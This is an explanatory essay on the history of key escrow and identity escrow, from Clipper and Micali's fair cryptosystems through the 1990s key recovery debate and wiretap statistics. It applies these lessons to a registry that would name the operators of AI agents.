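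Kilian and Leighton's repair is to have the user and the authorities make the key together. With the same small numbers as before, it works like this:

1. The authorities choose a random number, say 9, and commit to it. They send the user a sealed form of it that he cannot read and they cannot later change.
2. The user chooses 6 and announces 5 to the power 6, which is 8. He gives the holders checkable shares of the 6.
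3. The authorities reveal the 9 to the user, but not to the public. They calculate 5 to the power 9, which is 11, and multiply it by 8 to get the public key, 19.
4. The user adds 6 and 9 to get the private key, 15.

The user chose the 8 and the authorities chose the 9, each before seeing the other's number, so the user cannot steer the public key towards a value with a shadow key in it and the authorities cannot steer it towards a weak value. The procedure even protects a careless user who picks a birthday instead of a random number. A simpler procedure, in which the authorities offer a hundred ready-made keys and the user takes one, protects neither side, because all hundred might be weak and the user could still pick the one whose last few digits suited him.

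Kilian and Leighton claimed only that the repair stops the escrow system from helping criminals, who can still agree on a secret of their own or use another system. The rest of the directory would also need control, since somebody could register under a name like "John" followed by a long string of random characters and hide a key there.

The shadow key resembles the straw operator, since in both cases the holders have something genuine that isn't what the criminal uses. But the repair for shadow keys has no counterpart for names, because a registry can help make a new key but can only check a legal identity that existed before the operator registered.

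### Opening the wrong person's key

Escrow also needs a reliable link between a message and the person whose key the holders release. In 1995 the cryptographers Frankel and Yung showed in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* that neither Clipper nor Micali's system had one.

They tested Clipper on two real chips. A chip chooses its own initialization vector when encrypting, so they could not make the second chip encrypt under the first chip's access field. But a chip accepts a vector and an access field from outside when decrypting. They put the second chip in decryption mode, gave it the first chip's vector and access field, and had it decrypt a string of zeros. The output was the stream of bits that the chip uses to scramble text. They combined this stream with their own message by exclusive-or and attached the first chip's access field, and the second chip decrypted the result.

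A criminal who had spoken to an honest person over a Clipper device could therefore reuse that person's access field and session key to talk to an accomplice. The police would decrypt the access field, see the honest person's serial number, and ask the holders for that chip's unit key. Releasing it would expose every call the honest person made. Frankel and Yung suggest that a gang could run a premium-rate telephone service and collect access fields from callers. The attack gets harder if the two devices generate the session key jointly, because neither side can then choose it alone. On a voice call, the police might also notice that the speaker was someone else.

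They also strengthened one of Blaze's attacks. Two criminals can each generate an access field for a session key they are not using, send that field, and swap in a correct one just before decrypting. The police see real serial numbers and valid checksums, obtain the right unit key, and decrypt a useless session key. Neither a longer checksum nor a card that resets itself after ten bad fields would prevent this.

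Frankel and Yung object to Micali's system because the police may need the recipient's private key to read a message from a suspect. A suspect who wrote to many government officials could then force the holders to hand over all the officials' private keys. They conclude that "fair cryptosystems are not fair". This is true of systems in which only the recipient's private key can decrypt a message. In the version based on powers, each side derives the shared key from its own private key and the other's public key, so the police can read the messages with the suspect's private key.

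In a third attack, two accomplices disguise their messages as mail between two innocent people whose networks they can access. One inserts the message where the first person's mail leaves, and the other picks it up before it reaches the second person. The police would look at the wrong pair, or would ignore the traffic because wiretapping rules forbid them to listen to people who are not under suspicion.

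As a remedy, Frankel and Yung propose that senders sign their messages with a key that nobody holds in escrow. Keeping the signing key out of escrow matters for a registry of names as well. The shop in Leeds can hold heron-41's operator to sixty orders because only heron-41's private key could have signed them. If the registry in Dublin kept a copy of that key along with the operator's name, a dishonest clerk could sign a sixty-first order.

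### Leaving part of the key out

Under both Micali's design and the failsafe repair, the holders can open every key in the system as soon as they agree to. In 1995 Shamir proposed a limit that does not depend on the holders' behaviour. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* (Denning, 1997) describes his scheme as using a 256-bit encryption key, of which the user escrows 208 bits. The device picks the remaining 48 at random for each session or file, and nobody keeps a copy. With a warrant, the police get the 208 bits and try all 281 trillion possibilities for the rest, which Denning estimates would take about one minute on special hardware.

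A one-minute delay does not hinder a real investigation, but decrypting a million sessions would keep one such machine busy for almost two years. A government with a few hundred warrants would need only one machine, but it would need a great many to read everybody's messages. The protection weakens as computers get faster, although the designer can leave out more bits in later products.

In 1996 the software company Lotus used a similar principle in the international edition of Lotus Notes. The program encrypted data with 64-bit keys and attached 24 bits of each key, encrypted with a public key belonging to the US government. The government then had to search for only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to search for all 64, which takes about 17 million times as much work. The design also avoided the weakness that Blaze had found in Clipper, which relied on a checksum to validate the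 attached field. Because the government's encryption key was public, the receiving program could encrypt the 24 bits itself and check that the result matched the attached field.

Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser extended partial escrow to public-key systems and described their work in Denning's collection. They worried that a new government, or new management at a company, would misuse all the stored keys at once. Their scheme faced two problems. A user might leave too much of the key out of escrow, so the holders need proof that the missing part is short. Somebody might also search for the missing part before the holders released the rest.

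The small numbers illustrate how that could happen. Suppose the private key is 19 and the user splits it into 16, which the holders receive in shares, and 3, which nobody else gets. After a warrant, the holders recover the 16 and calculate 5 to the power 16, which is 3 modulo 23. The public key is 7, and 3 times 10 is 7 modulo 23, so 5 to the power of the missing part must be 10. They search for the power that gives 10 and find 3. If the registration procedure had revealed the 10, a single holder could have done this search years earlier for every user, and a later release of the shares would have revealed all the keys immediately. According to Bellare and Goldwasser, an earlier partial escrow scheme of Micali's allowed this. In their own scheme, the 10 stays hidden until enough holders have combined their shares, so the search cannot start before then.

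### Strangers as holders

Blaze (1996) took the opposite approach to untrustworthy holders and proposed dividing the key among thousands of them. In *Key Escrow without Escrow Agents*, a draft from May 1996, the owner of a key splits it into many shares, for example 5,000, any 500 of which are enough to recover it. The owner sends each share to a computer picked at random from across the internet and then destroys the list of recipients. Each share comes with a signature that proves it is genuine and a policy, which may be written in plain English, on when to release it.

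Nobody knows who has the shares, so the only way to recover a key is to broadcast a request to everyone. The policy might require holders to wait a week before answering. If the request is illegitimate, the real owner can use that week to notice it and broadcast a signed message asking the holders to refuse and to help trace the sender. The key can still be recovered if most of the computers disappear, as long as 500 remain.

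The police could ask the holders to break the policy in an emergency, but they would have to ask in public, perhaps on television, and persuade 500 strangers that the case deserved it. Blaze calls this "angry mob cryptanalysis". He thinks the dependence on many people's judgement may be the scheme's most important property, because no government can put secret pressure on holders it cannot find. That dependence is also a weakness, since a crowd might release the key of an unpopular person who had done nothing wrong, and would probably ignore a well-founded but dull request about tax fraud.

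Blaze called the scheme "rather half-baked" and did not propose it entirely seriously. The holders have no duty to keep their computers running or to read their messages, and an eavesdropper who learned where the shares went could attack the weakest sites without asking anyone. The published version, *Oblivious key escrow* (Blaze, 1996), adds oblivious multicast, a way of sending out the shares that helps hide who received them.

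A few months later, participants on a mailing list discussed using the scheme for names in a remailer, a service that forwards email under a pseudonym and keeps a table of real addresses so it can deliver replies. That table is an escrow of names, and strangers might hold the key to it. In a reply signed matt (1996), Blaze doubted that this would work. Recovering a key took a moderate amount of work, distributing the shares could take a great deal, and a remailer that regularly deleted its keys might be out of service for too long. He called the question largely open. The work would matter less for a registry of agents, which would look up an operator only when an order arrived, while a remailer needs its table for every reply.

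### Where the designs differ

In March 1996, *A Taxonomy for Key Escrow Encryption Systems* (Denning and Branstad, 1996) compared 29 products and proposals. It divided each into the user's device, the holders, and the equipment that decrypts for the police. The main choices about the holders are who makes the key, how many holders must cooperate, and what they release. The table compares the designs above on these choices, including Blaze's, which appeared two months after the taxonomy and so is not in it.

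| Design | Who makes the key | Holders needed | What they release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair cryptosystem, 1992 | The user | All, or k of n | The private key, or in one version keys for certain dates |
| Clipper, 1993 | A government workstation | Both of two | The chip's permanent key |
| Threshold decryption, 1993 | The user | k of n | Help with one session key at a time |
| Failsafe escrow, 1994 | The user and the authorities | k of n | The private key |
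| Shamir's partial escrow, 1995 | The user or manufacturer | Not specified | 208 of 256 bits |
| Bellare and Goldwasser's partial escrow, 1995 | The user | k of n | The private key except for a short part |
| Blaze's strangers, 1996 | The owner | 500 of 5,000 in his example | The whole key |

Clipper's critics had complained that a released unit key could decrypt a chip's calls from any date. Threshold decryption, which Frankel and Yung proposed with Yvo Desmedt, avoids this problem because the holders never hand over their shares. For each session, every holder uses its share to do part of the calculation, and the police combine the results into that session's key. When the warrant ends, the holders stop doing these calculations. The drawback is that they have to take part in every decryption, which may be too slow for live calls. Other proposals made the keys depend on the date, so that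 the holders could release the keys for a set period, such as the first two weeks of May, without helping with each decryption.

Denning and Branstad also distinguish devices that can cheat while talking to an unmodified device from those that can cheat only with an accomplice. They consider the first kind the greatest threat because the other party does not have to cooperate. Blaze's forged access field is an example of the first kind, while shadow keys are of the second because the sender has to know about them.

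Their list of desirable properties includes accountability, the ability to identify a holder who releases a key without authority. Shamir's scheme does not provide this. Holders 1 and 2 in the example can work out the whole line, and so holder 3's share of 9. If the secret leaks, the leak does not show which two holders were responsible, and the guilty pair could publish holder 3's share to blame him.

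### What splitting buys

Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, meaning that it would give its share to someone with no right to it or let a thief take it. A secret with a single holder then has a 5% chance of leaking. If two holders must both cooperate to reveal the secret, it leaks only if both are corrupt, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

In a 3-of-5 scheme, the key leaks if at least three holders are corrupt. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that a given three are corrupt and the other two are not is 0.05³ × 0.95². There are ten ways to choose the three, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is about 0.113%. Adding the small chances of four and five gives 0.12%.

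The same method gives the chance that a valid request succeeds. Suppose each holder is available 95% of the time and has otherwise lost its share, gone out of business or failed to answer.

| Arrangement | Secret leaks | Valid request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 95% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 77% |

Clipper's 2-of-2 arrangement, in which both holders must cooperate, leaks less often than a single holder but fails twice as many lawful requests. Micali's version, in which all five holders must cooperate, almost never leaks but fails almost a quarter of lawful requests. A 3-of-5 arrangement, in which any three holders are enough, leaks less often and fails fewer lawful requests than either a single holder or Clipper's two, which is why Shamir recommends a bare majority.

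If the 5% is the risk per year and nobody ever replaces the shares, each holder's share has a 40% chance of leaking within ten years, and the chance that three or more of the five leak is 32%. If the holders replace their shares every year, a thief has to collect three within the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to about 1.2%. A registry that keeps names for decades would need this renewal more than a wiretap system whose users could change their keys.

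A scheme with a very large group of holders, by contrast, is extremely safe until the typical computer on the internet becomes slightly less secure than the scheme's designer assumed. In Blaze's example, any 500 of 5,000 holders can recover the key. If each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt, about 250 are corrupt, and the chance of reaching 500 is practically zero. At 10% the chance is about one half, and at 12% reaching 500 is almost certain.

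### One order for every holder

These figures assume that the holders fail independently, which is not true if one authority can order all of them to comply. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such an authority improperly demands the secret and the holders obey. The risk of a leak then rises from 0.12% to 1.1% under 3-of-5, and from almost nothing to 1% under 5-of-5. Adding holders cannot reduce the risk below 1%. If the chance of an improper order is 5%, the five-holder schemes are no safer than a single holder was without that risk. If the authority is certain to make the demand, the secret leaks for any k and n.

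The availability figures improve, however, because holders who must obey will answer valid requests more reliably. A state that wants its escrow to work therefore has good reason to give itself the power to compel them.

Both of Clipper's key holders answered to the same president as the FBI. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) points out that an escrow holder in ordinary commerce is a disinterested outsider who is liable for mistakes and misconduct. No such outsider held either half of Clipper's unit keys. The 2-of-2 arithmetic describes the risk from a bribed clerk or a burglar, but it is of very little use for judging the risk from the government.

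Micali suggested federal judges as key holders, and called it "absolutely remote" that someone could corrupt five out of five. Judges are more independent of the police than the Treasury is. But while a briber would have to corrupt each judge separately, a new statute or a higher court's ruling would bind all five at once, and honest judges would follow it. Micali concedes that in a totalitarian state the holders might routinely conspire to rebuild every key, but replies that a dictator would ban cryptography first anyway. That is probably right about future messages, but the police could still use the shares to decrypt whatever they had already recorded, and a register of names would identify people who had acted under pseudonyms years before.

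Shares can instead go to holders who answer to different governments. Blaze suggests requiring shares from several legal and political territories, and Frankel and Yung note that an international system would need holders whom mutually distrustful countries accept. In a 3-of-5 scheme where no country has more than two holders, no government can recover a secret by commanding only its own holders. A lawful request then needs help from abroad, so the 99.9% figure no longer applies to a court with only domestic powers.

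Another response is to make sure that people notice. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, by Yifan He and colleagues, describes China's divided register. They acknowledge that a state defeats the division if it can compel both agencies, and that threshold schemes have the same limit when all the holders are in one country. They argue that the division at least leaves a record in each agency. But an official record protects people only if somebody outside the state can read it. Blaze's broadcast makes the request itself public before anyone answers it.

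Partial escrow is the only design here that still requires computing work after every holder has handed over its share of the key, and it could be applied to names. A registry could encrypt each operator's file with a key that has 48 bits left out of escrow, if it also deleted the readable copy it made when it checked the passport. The shop in Leeds would wait an extra minute for its defendant's name. A government that seized the registry's million files would, on the same 1995 estimate, need almost two years of machine time to read them all, or about a day with 700 machines.

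## Key recovery and its defeat, 1995 to 2000

While cryptographers worked on better ways to split a key, the Clinton administration looked for new escrow holders. In the July 1994 letter that limited Clipper to voice calls, Vice President Gore also offered to develop a replacement with industry. According to the National Research Council, the new system would run in software, use a cipher that was not secret, remain voluntary and let private companies hold the keys. Clipper had sold poorly. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone devices, including some models without the chip.

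### Export licences for escrowed keys

Export controls were still the government's main tool. In 1995 companies could easily export software with 40-bit keys, which a government could find by trying every possible key. That summer the administration offered to treat software with 64-bit keys the same way if it was "properly escrowed".

Draft rules from November 1995 set requirements for key escrow products. A product had to refuse to encrypt until the user had deposited the key with an approved holder. Each message had to identify that holder and contain enough information to find the key. The product could not communicate with one whose escrow feature had been disabled, and could not use keys longer than 64 bits. A holder can release an 80-bit key as easily as a 64-bit one, so the length limit makes more sense as insurance for cases where the government could not get the key from the holder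 or did not want to ask.

NIST's draft *Key Escrow Agent Criteria* (1 December 1995) set out who could hold escrowed keys. The company had to keep two copies of each key in separate places, ensure that no single person's failure could expose one, log every request and carry insurance. It needed at least one employee with a SECRET clearance to handle intelligence requests. For products sold in the United States, foreigners could own no more than a quarter of the company's stock. The company had to conceal whose key the government had requested. NIST had not decided whether users could ever hold their own keys, because the police needed a holder independent of the person under surveillance.

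NIST expected that some holders would be able to identify users from the deposited keys and the information stored with them. Those companies would have kept a register of names along with the keys.

Private key holders solved one of Clipper's problems because they did not answer to the president, but the National Research Council pointed out that they created others. Criminals might infiltrate a key-holding company or even set one up, and a company competing on price might spend too little on security. A company that held its own keys might have to tell its senior managers that the police were tapping them. Government holders were at least politically accountable, though one of Clipper's two, the Treasury, conducted wiretaps itself.

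### The 1996 National Academies report

These comments come from a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The committee published its report in May 1996, while the export rules were still drafts. Thirteen of its sixteen members were cleared to see classified material. Those thirteen concluded that such material mattered in particular cases but was not essential to the policy debate, although people on both sides of such debates often hear that secret facts would change their minds.

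The committee accepted that the police had a legitimate need and that encryption would seriously impair some investigations. Its main recommendations, according to the National Research Council, were:

- No law should prevent anyone from making, selling or using any form of encryption in the United States.
- The executive and Congress should make policy through open public discussion, and follow the market more closely.
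- Companies should be able to export products using 56-bit DES easily.
- Companies should be able to export stronger products to approved firms that agreed to provide decrypted information in response to a lawful request.

The last of these is an alternative to escrow. The firm keeps its own keys and the government goes to the firm for them, so no outside holder accumulates other people's keys. This works when the firm is a witness in the investigation, but poorly when its managers are suspects.

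The committee recommended that the government try out escrow for its own communications (*NRC Cryptography Report*, 1996, a mailing-list copy of the recommendations). Nobody had operated such a system at scale, so nobody knew how often its procedures would fail. A statement released with the report, which Gillogly (1996) forwarded to a mailing list, contrasted such exploration with the "aggressive promotion" of the time and predicted that government policy could at most delay the spread of encryption.

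The administration kept promoting key escrow, which officials now called key recovery. In export rules issued in December 1996, the Commerce Department envisaged "a worldwide key management infrastructure" based on key recovery. Key holders had to answer a government request within two hours, day or night. Companies that committed to building key recovery into future products received better export terms, and members of the Key Recovery Alliance, an industry group, began developing such products.

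### What the government demanded

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and security engineers published the most thorough technical criticism of the plan. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) set aside whether police access was desirable and examined what providing it would require. The group included Blaze and Bellovin, as well as Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA.

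They argued that the harm would come from what governments demanded of key recovery, whatever the design. It made little difference whether the holders were public or private, whether they split the keys, or whether they released a permanent key, a session key or only the decrypted text. Three demands caused most of the trouble:

- **Covert access.** The police would obtain keys without the owner's knowledge or consent.
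- **Universal adoption.** Nearly everyone would use key recovery, including people who got nothing from it.
- **Speed.** Holders would release keys within two hours, at any time.

Officials had presented key recovery as something businesses wanted anyway, since an employee might lose a key or leave the company. Abelson and colleagues agreed that a company might want a spare key to its stored files. But it has hardly any use for a spare key to a telephone call, because if the key fails, the two devices can agree on another. A company also has no reason to hide a recovery from its staff, and a supervisor who knows everyone involved can usually handle it. Users therefore wanted a cheap local backup, while the police wanted a secret, worldwide and very fast service run by outside parties.

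### The harm from each demand

Covert access hides abuse from the person most likely to notice it. If somebody tricks a bank into releasing a customer's money, the customer sees the loss on the next statement, but the owner of a recovered key sees nothing and can rely only on the honesty and care of strangers. Insiders might sell keys or give them up under blackmail, and a national police force might use its access to help its country's companies.

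Universal adoption would make the key holders very attractive targets. One stolen key might open all of a company's data, and a holder's own private key might open far more. Each encrypted message would also have to identify its key holder, which would show thieves where to look. Splitting keys would reduce the danger but at least double the holders' costs, and the police would still have to assemble the whole key quickly in one place.

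The key recovery system would also be enormous. Abelson and colleagues expected it to involve thousands of products and key holders, about 100 million internet users and hundreds of billions of session keys by 2000. In the United States alone, more than 17,000 police organisations might request keys.

"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" listed eight tasks that a key holder would have to complete for each request: identify the officer, authenticate the court order, confirm which user and data the order covers, check the dates, recover the key, put it in the right format, send it securely and record everything. Completing them all within two hours would allow an average of 15 minutes for each.

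A clerk on a night shift might receive a request for a key from a sheriff's office in another state that she has never dealt with and whose court orders she wouldn't recognize. She could telephone, but the number on the request may belong to a forger. Passports and badges are easy to counterfeit. An electronic signature is much harder to forge, but if the officer's signing key is itself in escrow, a thief who obtains it from one holder can use it to request keys from all the others.

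Key recovery for calls also destroys forward secrecy, the property that stealing current keys does not expose past conversations. Ordinary secure telephones have this property because they discard each session key after the call. With key recovery, somebody must keep the means of decrypting the call for years, during which the holder might go bankrupt, neglect its security or be bought by a competitor of the user.

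Abelson and colleagues said the total cost could be many billions of dollars but did not calculate it. They explained how costs and risks trade off. In the cheapest design, every device encrypts its session keys with one public key belonging to the holder. Several commercial products worked almost exactly this way. The design is simple enough that it might be provably secure under certain assumptions, but a thief who steals the matching private key can read everything. If the holder has a separate key for each user, a theft exposes less, but somebody has to distribute and protect all the keys.

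### How strong the argument was

The argument is a forecast, since nobody ever ran a system of this size. The paper's main evidence from experience is that Clipper had several flaws even though it was designed by the NSA, perhaps the most capable cryptographic organisation in the world. That supports the claim that key recovery is hard to get right. But Blaze's attack exposed nobody's messages, so it is weaker evidence that keys would leak.

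The National Research Council's committee had also raised a possibility that the eleven authors did not pursue. A well-funded holder might protect a key better than its owner does, making the additional risk from the holder negligible. The committee added that the risk of escrow depends on what it is compared with. Most telephone calls in 1996 were unencrypted, and anyone with access to the junction box in the basement could listen, so escrowed encryption would have been an improvement for most people, though worse than unescrowed encryption. The comparison with unencrypted calls became less relevant as unescrowed encryption became cheap and common.

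Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) reissued the report as *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, with a new preface answering their critics. Some had accused them of assuming one huge central database. They replied that the problems came from the demands on the system and its scale, and would also affect many small key holders. Others had pointed to the Key Recovery Alliance's products. Abelson and colleagues replied that a company can easily build a small system that recovers keys for the right person, but that it is much harder to prevent a worldwide system from ever giving keys to the wrong person. They added that the government's export specifications tested only whether the right person could get the keys, and that they knew of no proposal anyone had analysed for the harder problem.

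### Certifying a key and holding one

People who trade online need certification authorities, which issue certificates. Building key recovery into these authorities was tempting because anyone who needed a certificate would then have to accept escrow too. A White House working paper of May 1996 appeared to call for one infrastructure for both certification and key recovery.

Abelson and colleagues replied that the connection makes no technical sense. A certification authority handles public keys and never learns the private ones. A thief who steals the authority's own signing key can issue false certificates, which is serious, but the theft does not expose users' private keys. A recovery holder can read its users' messages, so a theft from it may expose all of those messages.

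They also argued that nobody ever needs to put a signing key in escrow:

- If the owner loses it, the authority cancels the old certificate and issues one for a new key. The old signatures can still be checked, because that takes only the public key.
- If someone else has a copy, a signature no longer proves who signed, so the owner can deny a contract and a thief can create one.
- The police want to read messages, and a signing key does not decrypt anything.

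The rule was awkward for the government because some keys both sign and encrypt, so exempting signing keys would also exempt some encryption keys. Two people with certified signing keys can also use them to agree on a session key that no escrow holder ever sees. A trustworthy system of certificates would therefore have helped people communicate beyond the government's reach.

A registry of AI agents does not have this conflict, because a court that wants a name does not need any of the agent's keys. The registry does, however, hold a secret about every customer, because its certificates carry pseudonyms, whereas an ordinary certification authority prints the holder's name in the certificate. A thief who took the Dublin registry's signing key could invent agents that nobody operates, but only until the registry cancelled the certificates. The registry could not reverse the theft of its file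 of names, which would let the thief unmask every operator.

### The same demands for an operator's name

An order to name an agent's operator rarely needs to be secret, because the shop still has its evidence after the operator is warned. Even a wiretap is secret only for a time, since US law normally requires the authorities to tell the target afterwards. In a criminal investigation, a judge could authorise secrecy if a warned operator might flee or delete the agent's logs. The registry would not have to be built around secrecy, so most operators could watch for improper requests themselves.

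There is also little reason to release a name within two hours. An agent that is breaking into a hospital's network needs to be stopped immediately, but the hospital can block it without learning who runs it, and the registry can cancel its certificate without releasing the name. The registry could also forward an urgent warning to the operator. A clerk with a week to check a court order can look up the court's telephone number independently and ask whether the judge signed it.

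A registry of agent operators raises the same demand for universal adoption as key escrow, because it cannot name an operator who never registered, just as an escrow holder cannot decrypt a call made on some other device. But two criminals who want to avoid escrow can agree to use another telephone without anyone else's consent, whereas an agent usually wants something from a stranger, such as headphones, and the stranger can refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The shop has a strong interest in refusing, since it would lose the £5,400.

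This pressure is weaker when an agent does not need permission. An agent can break into a network, or imitate a person using an ordinary browser, without showing anyone a certificate. A registry enforced by shops would therefore work better against customer fraud than against intrusion, and authorities would have the same difficulty finding agents that ignored a law requiring registration.

Some of the risks that Abelson and colleagues described do not depend on access being secret or fast. A register of operators' names can still have corrupt staff, and it is still a concentrated target. Genuine requests may even be harder to recognise, because any business with a legal claim, not just the police, could ask a court for a name. The main advantage over key recovery is that there is time to check each request.

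Names can have something like forward secrecy too. If the registry deletes an operator's file once the time limit for bringing a claim has passed, a later theft or government cannot expose that operator. Deleting it sooner would protect the operator better but leave some victims without a defendant.

### The case for the police

The government had a better answer to the objection that criminals would avoid escrow than NIST's weak reply in 1994, and the National Research Council's report explains it. Many criminals use whatever telephone is at hand, as they did for decades despite knowing about wiretaps. If the ordinary telephone had escrow, careless criminals would use it, and might speak more freely because they thought it was secure. Careful criminals would buy something else, but would still have to talk to suppliers and acquaintances who had not. If companies instead built strong encryption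 without escrow into everything, even careless criminals would have unbreakable protection without any effort.

On this view, escrow could work without catching everyone, as long as it was the default. The administration saw two alternatives to escrow. It could do nothing and risk losing wiretaps, or it could promote encryption weak enough to break, which would also expose everybody to other eavesdroppers. Escrow also had an advantage for the person under surveillance, because a dishonest officer could tap an unencrypted line alone but would have to go through a key holder that keeps records to hear an escrowed call.

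Clint Brooks, who developed the key escrow idea at the NSA, gave his account in a 2020 alumni magazine, which Gilmore (2025) quotes and disputes in *NSA's Clint Brooks retrospective on key escrow*. According to Brooks, the agency had worked with US allies for years to keep commercial encryption weak enough to break. An NSA director compared this to keeping a finger in a dike that was about to burst, and said the agency needed a new strategy. Seen this way, escrow was more open than the policy it replaced, because the public would get strong encryption and the government would get access through a published procedure.

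Brooks hoped to use the internet for "a national deliberation" on the idea, a hope he later called naive. Instead, according to *Nervous System*, a history by the consulting firm BRG, FBI Director William Sessions telephoned AT&T's chief executive, Robert Allen, and asked him to use the government's chips. AT&T agreed on condition that escrow became a national standard, and its production schedule then determined the government's timetable. The National Research Council concluded that the secretive process had tainted escrow and made it difficult to discuss its merits calmly.

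Brooks blames deliberate misinformation by opponents. John Gilmore, who co-founded the EFF and co-wrote the 1997 report, replies that the NSA never answered the opponents' real questions, such as why other governments would not demand the same access. He also cites the FBI's COINTELPRO campaign, which spied on and smeared lawful political groups, as a reason to doubt promises of restraint. Both men were participants, but the published record supports Gilmore on one point, since NIST kept government escrow holders in 1994 despite the public comments.

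### The end of the export controls

Abelson and colleagues reported that by mid-1998 neither industry nor government had produced a key recovery system that met both the government's demands and users' need for security at a reasonable cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* dates the administration's change of policy to that year. In 2000 the government relaxed the export rules to let companies sell mass-market products with strong encryption abroad without a special licence. Key recovery had depended on the earlier rules, and the campaign for it ended when they were relaxed.

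Gilmore attributes the retreat to a lawsuit brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish his encryption software and won on appeal. Blaze emphasises economics. By the 1990s software was becoming able to encrypt at almost no extra cost, but Clipper required people to buy special hardware. He doubts that escrow would have succeeded even if his attack had failed. The explanations are compatible, since a company with free, strong software and a growing foreign market had good reason to want the controls lifted.

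### What the wiretap reports show

During the dispute, the police warned that encryption without escrow would defeat lawful wiretaps, a prediction that can be checked. US judges and prosecutors must report every wiretap in a criminal investigation, and since the early 2000s the published totals have included how many wiretaps involved encryption and how many times it prevented officials from getting the plain text.

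In 2011 Blaze noted that of the 3,194 wiretaps authorised in 2010, six had encountered encryption, and none of the six had failed because of it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2010* confirms this and adds that all six were state wiretaps. Blaze argued that this was because encryption protects a message only in transit, so the police can often get the same words from the suspect's computer or from a company that stores them. He concluded that law enforcement's worst fears had not come true.

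That was true when he wrote it, but it did not last. Boing Boing (2013) relayed a Wired report that encryption had defeated court-approved wiretaps for the first time, and the number of such cases later rose steeply.

| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Officials could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6 | 0 |
| 2013 | 41 | 9 |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

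The 2013 figures come from International Business Times' *Phone Wiretaps Increase As Cost Of Warrants Drops by 25%*, the 2015 figures from The Washington Times (2016), and the 2020 figures from the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. The last two rows are sums of the state and federal totals that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts published for 2024 and in its *Wiretap Report 2025*.

In 2025 encryption appeared in 30% of the 1,735 authorised wiretaps, or 37% excluding the 329 on which prosecutors had not yet reported. Officials failed to decrypt 93% of the encrypted wiretaps. The administration's prediction about careless criminals therefore looks much more accurate than it did in 2011, though it came true about two decades late, when ordinary messaging and calling services began to encrypt by default.

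The figures are imprecise. In 2013 state officials reported for the first time 52 encrypted wiretaps from earlier years, all of which they had decrypted, so the early counts were too low. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) reports that the FBI's Amy Hess argued the statistics were misleading because agents who expect encryption don't apply for a wiretap at all. This is plausible, and the number of wiretaps did fall by 58% between 2015 and 2025. But other things also affected that number, including the Drug Enforcement Administration's clearing of a backlog in 2024, and applications that agents never made can't be counted.

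A wiretap that meets encryption may still produce ordinary calls and messages. Prosecutors attributed 5,633 arrests to wiretaps in 2025, up from 4,711 in 2010, although there were little more than half as many wiretaps. The totals measure what police lose without escrow, but not how many keys thieves or officials would have misused under it.

The reports also show that judges refused one application in 2010 and none in 2015. This may be because prosecutors bring only strong cases, or because judges approve almost any application in the proper form. The same doubt applies to orders that unmask an operator, except that an operator who is warned can send a lawyer to argue against the order.

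## Escrowing a name instead of a message, 1991 to 2006

While the US government and its critics argued over keys to messages, a few cryptographers worked on the less famous problem of how to let people act anonymously but still identify one of them when necessary. In 1991 David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures, which let any member of a group sign a message on the group's behalf. Anyone can check that a member signed it, but only a designated manager can find out which one. If a company gave all its buyers group signing keys, a supplier would know that an order came from the company without knowing which buyer had placed it.

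In the early schemes, as Chow, Zhang and Zhang describe them, the manager admitted members and could open signatures at will. Later designs split these powers between an issuer, which admits members, and an opener, which recovers names.

Electronic cash raised a similar problem. In the systems Chaum designed in the 1980s, a bank signs a digital coin without seeing its serial number, so when a shop deposits the coin, the bank cannot tell which customer withdrew it. That protects ordinary shoppers, but also blackmailers and money launderers. In the mid-1990s, several groups of cryptographers added a trustee who could link a coin to a customer.

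### Names left at the gate

In 1998 *Identity Escrow*, by Joe Kilian and IBM's Erez Petrank, turned these ideas into a general method for controlling access. Kilian had earlier found the shadow keys that defeated Micali's system. One of the paper's examples is a parking garage, whose owner needs to know that a driver is entitled to enter but normally has no reason to know who the driver is. If somebody commits a murder in the garage, however, the owner and the police will want to know who was there. An owner who must choose in advance between collecting every name and collecting none will probably collect them all.

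With identity escrow, the driver proves that he may enter and leaves his name in encrypted form. The garage owner cannot read the name but can check that a third party could. This gives the driver more privacy than showing an identity card at the gate, whereas key escrow only made encrypted calls less private. The owner also has a reason to enforce identity escrow, because the escrowed name is there for his benefit. Kilian and Petrank point out that both people on an escrowed call lose by complying and gain by evading, so neither has a reason to enforce key escrow.

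The registry in Dublin keeps a file of names that a clerk could look through. Under identity escrow, the shop in Leeds keeps the encrypted name and the opener keeps only a key, so the opener has nothing to read until a shop sends it an encrypted name. Kilian and Petrank suggest that the opener could leave the key in secure hardware in a bank vault. The issuer still knows who its members are, but not what they do. The arrangement would fail if a government seized both the key and the shops' records, since it could then decrypt years of names at once.

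### One order, step by step

The simplified scheme below combines parts of several designs. It uses powers of 5 modulo 23, as the example of Micali's system did. The opener chooses a private key, 6, and publishes 5 to the power 6, which is 8 modulo 23.

1. **Joining.** The consultant in Toronto shows the issuer his passport. His agent picks a private number, 3, and calculates a tag from it, 5 to the power 3, which is 10. The issuer records that tag 10 belongs to the consultant and gives the agent a certificate for it. The issuer never sees the 3.
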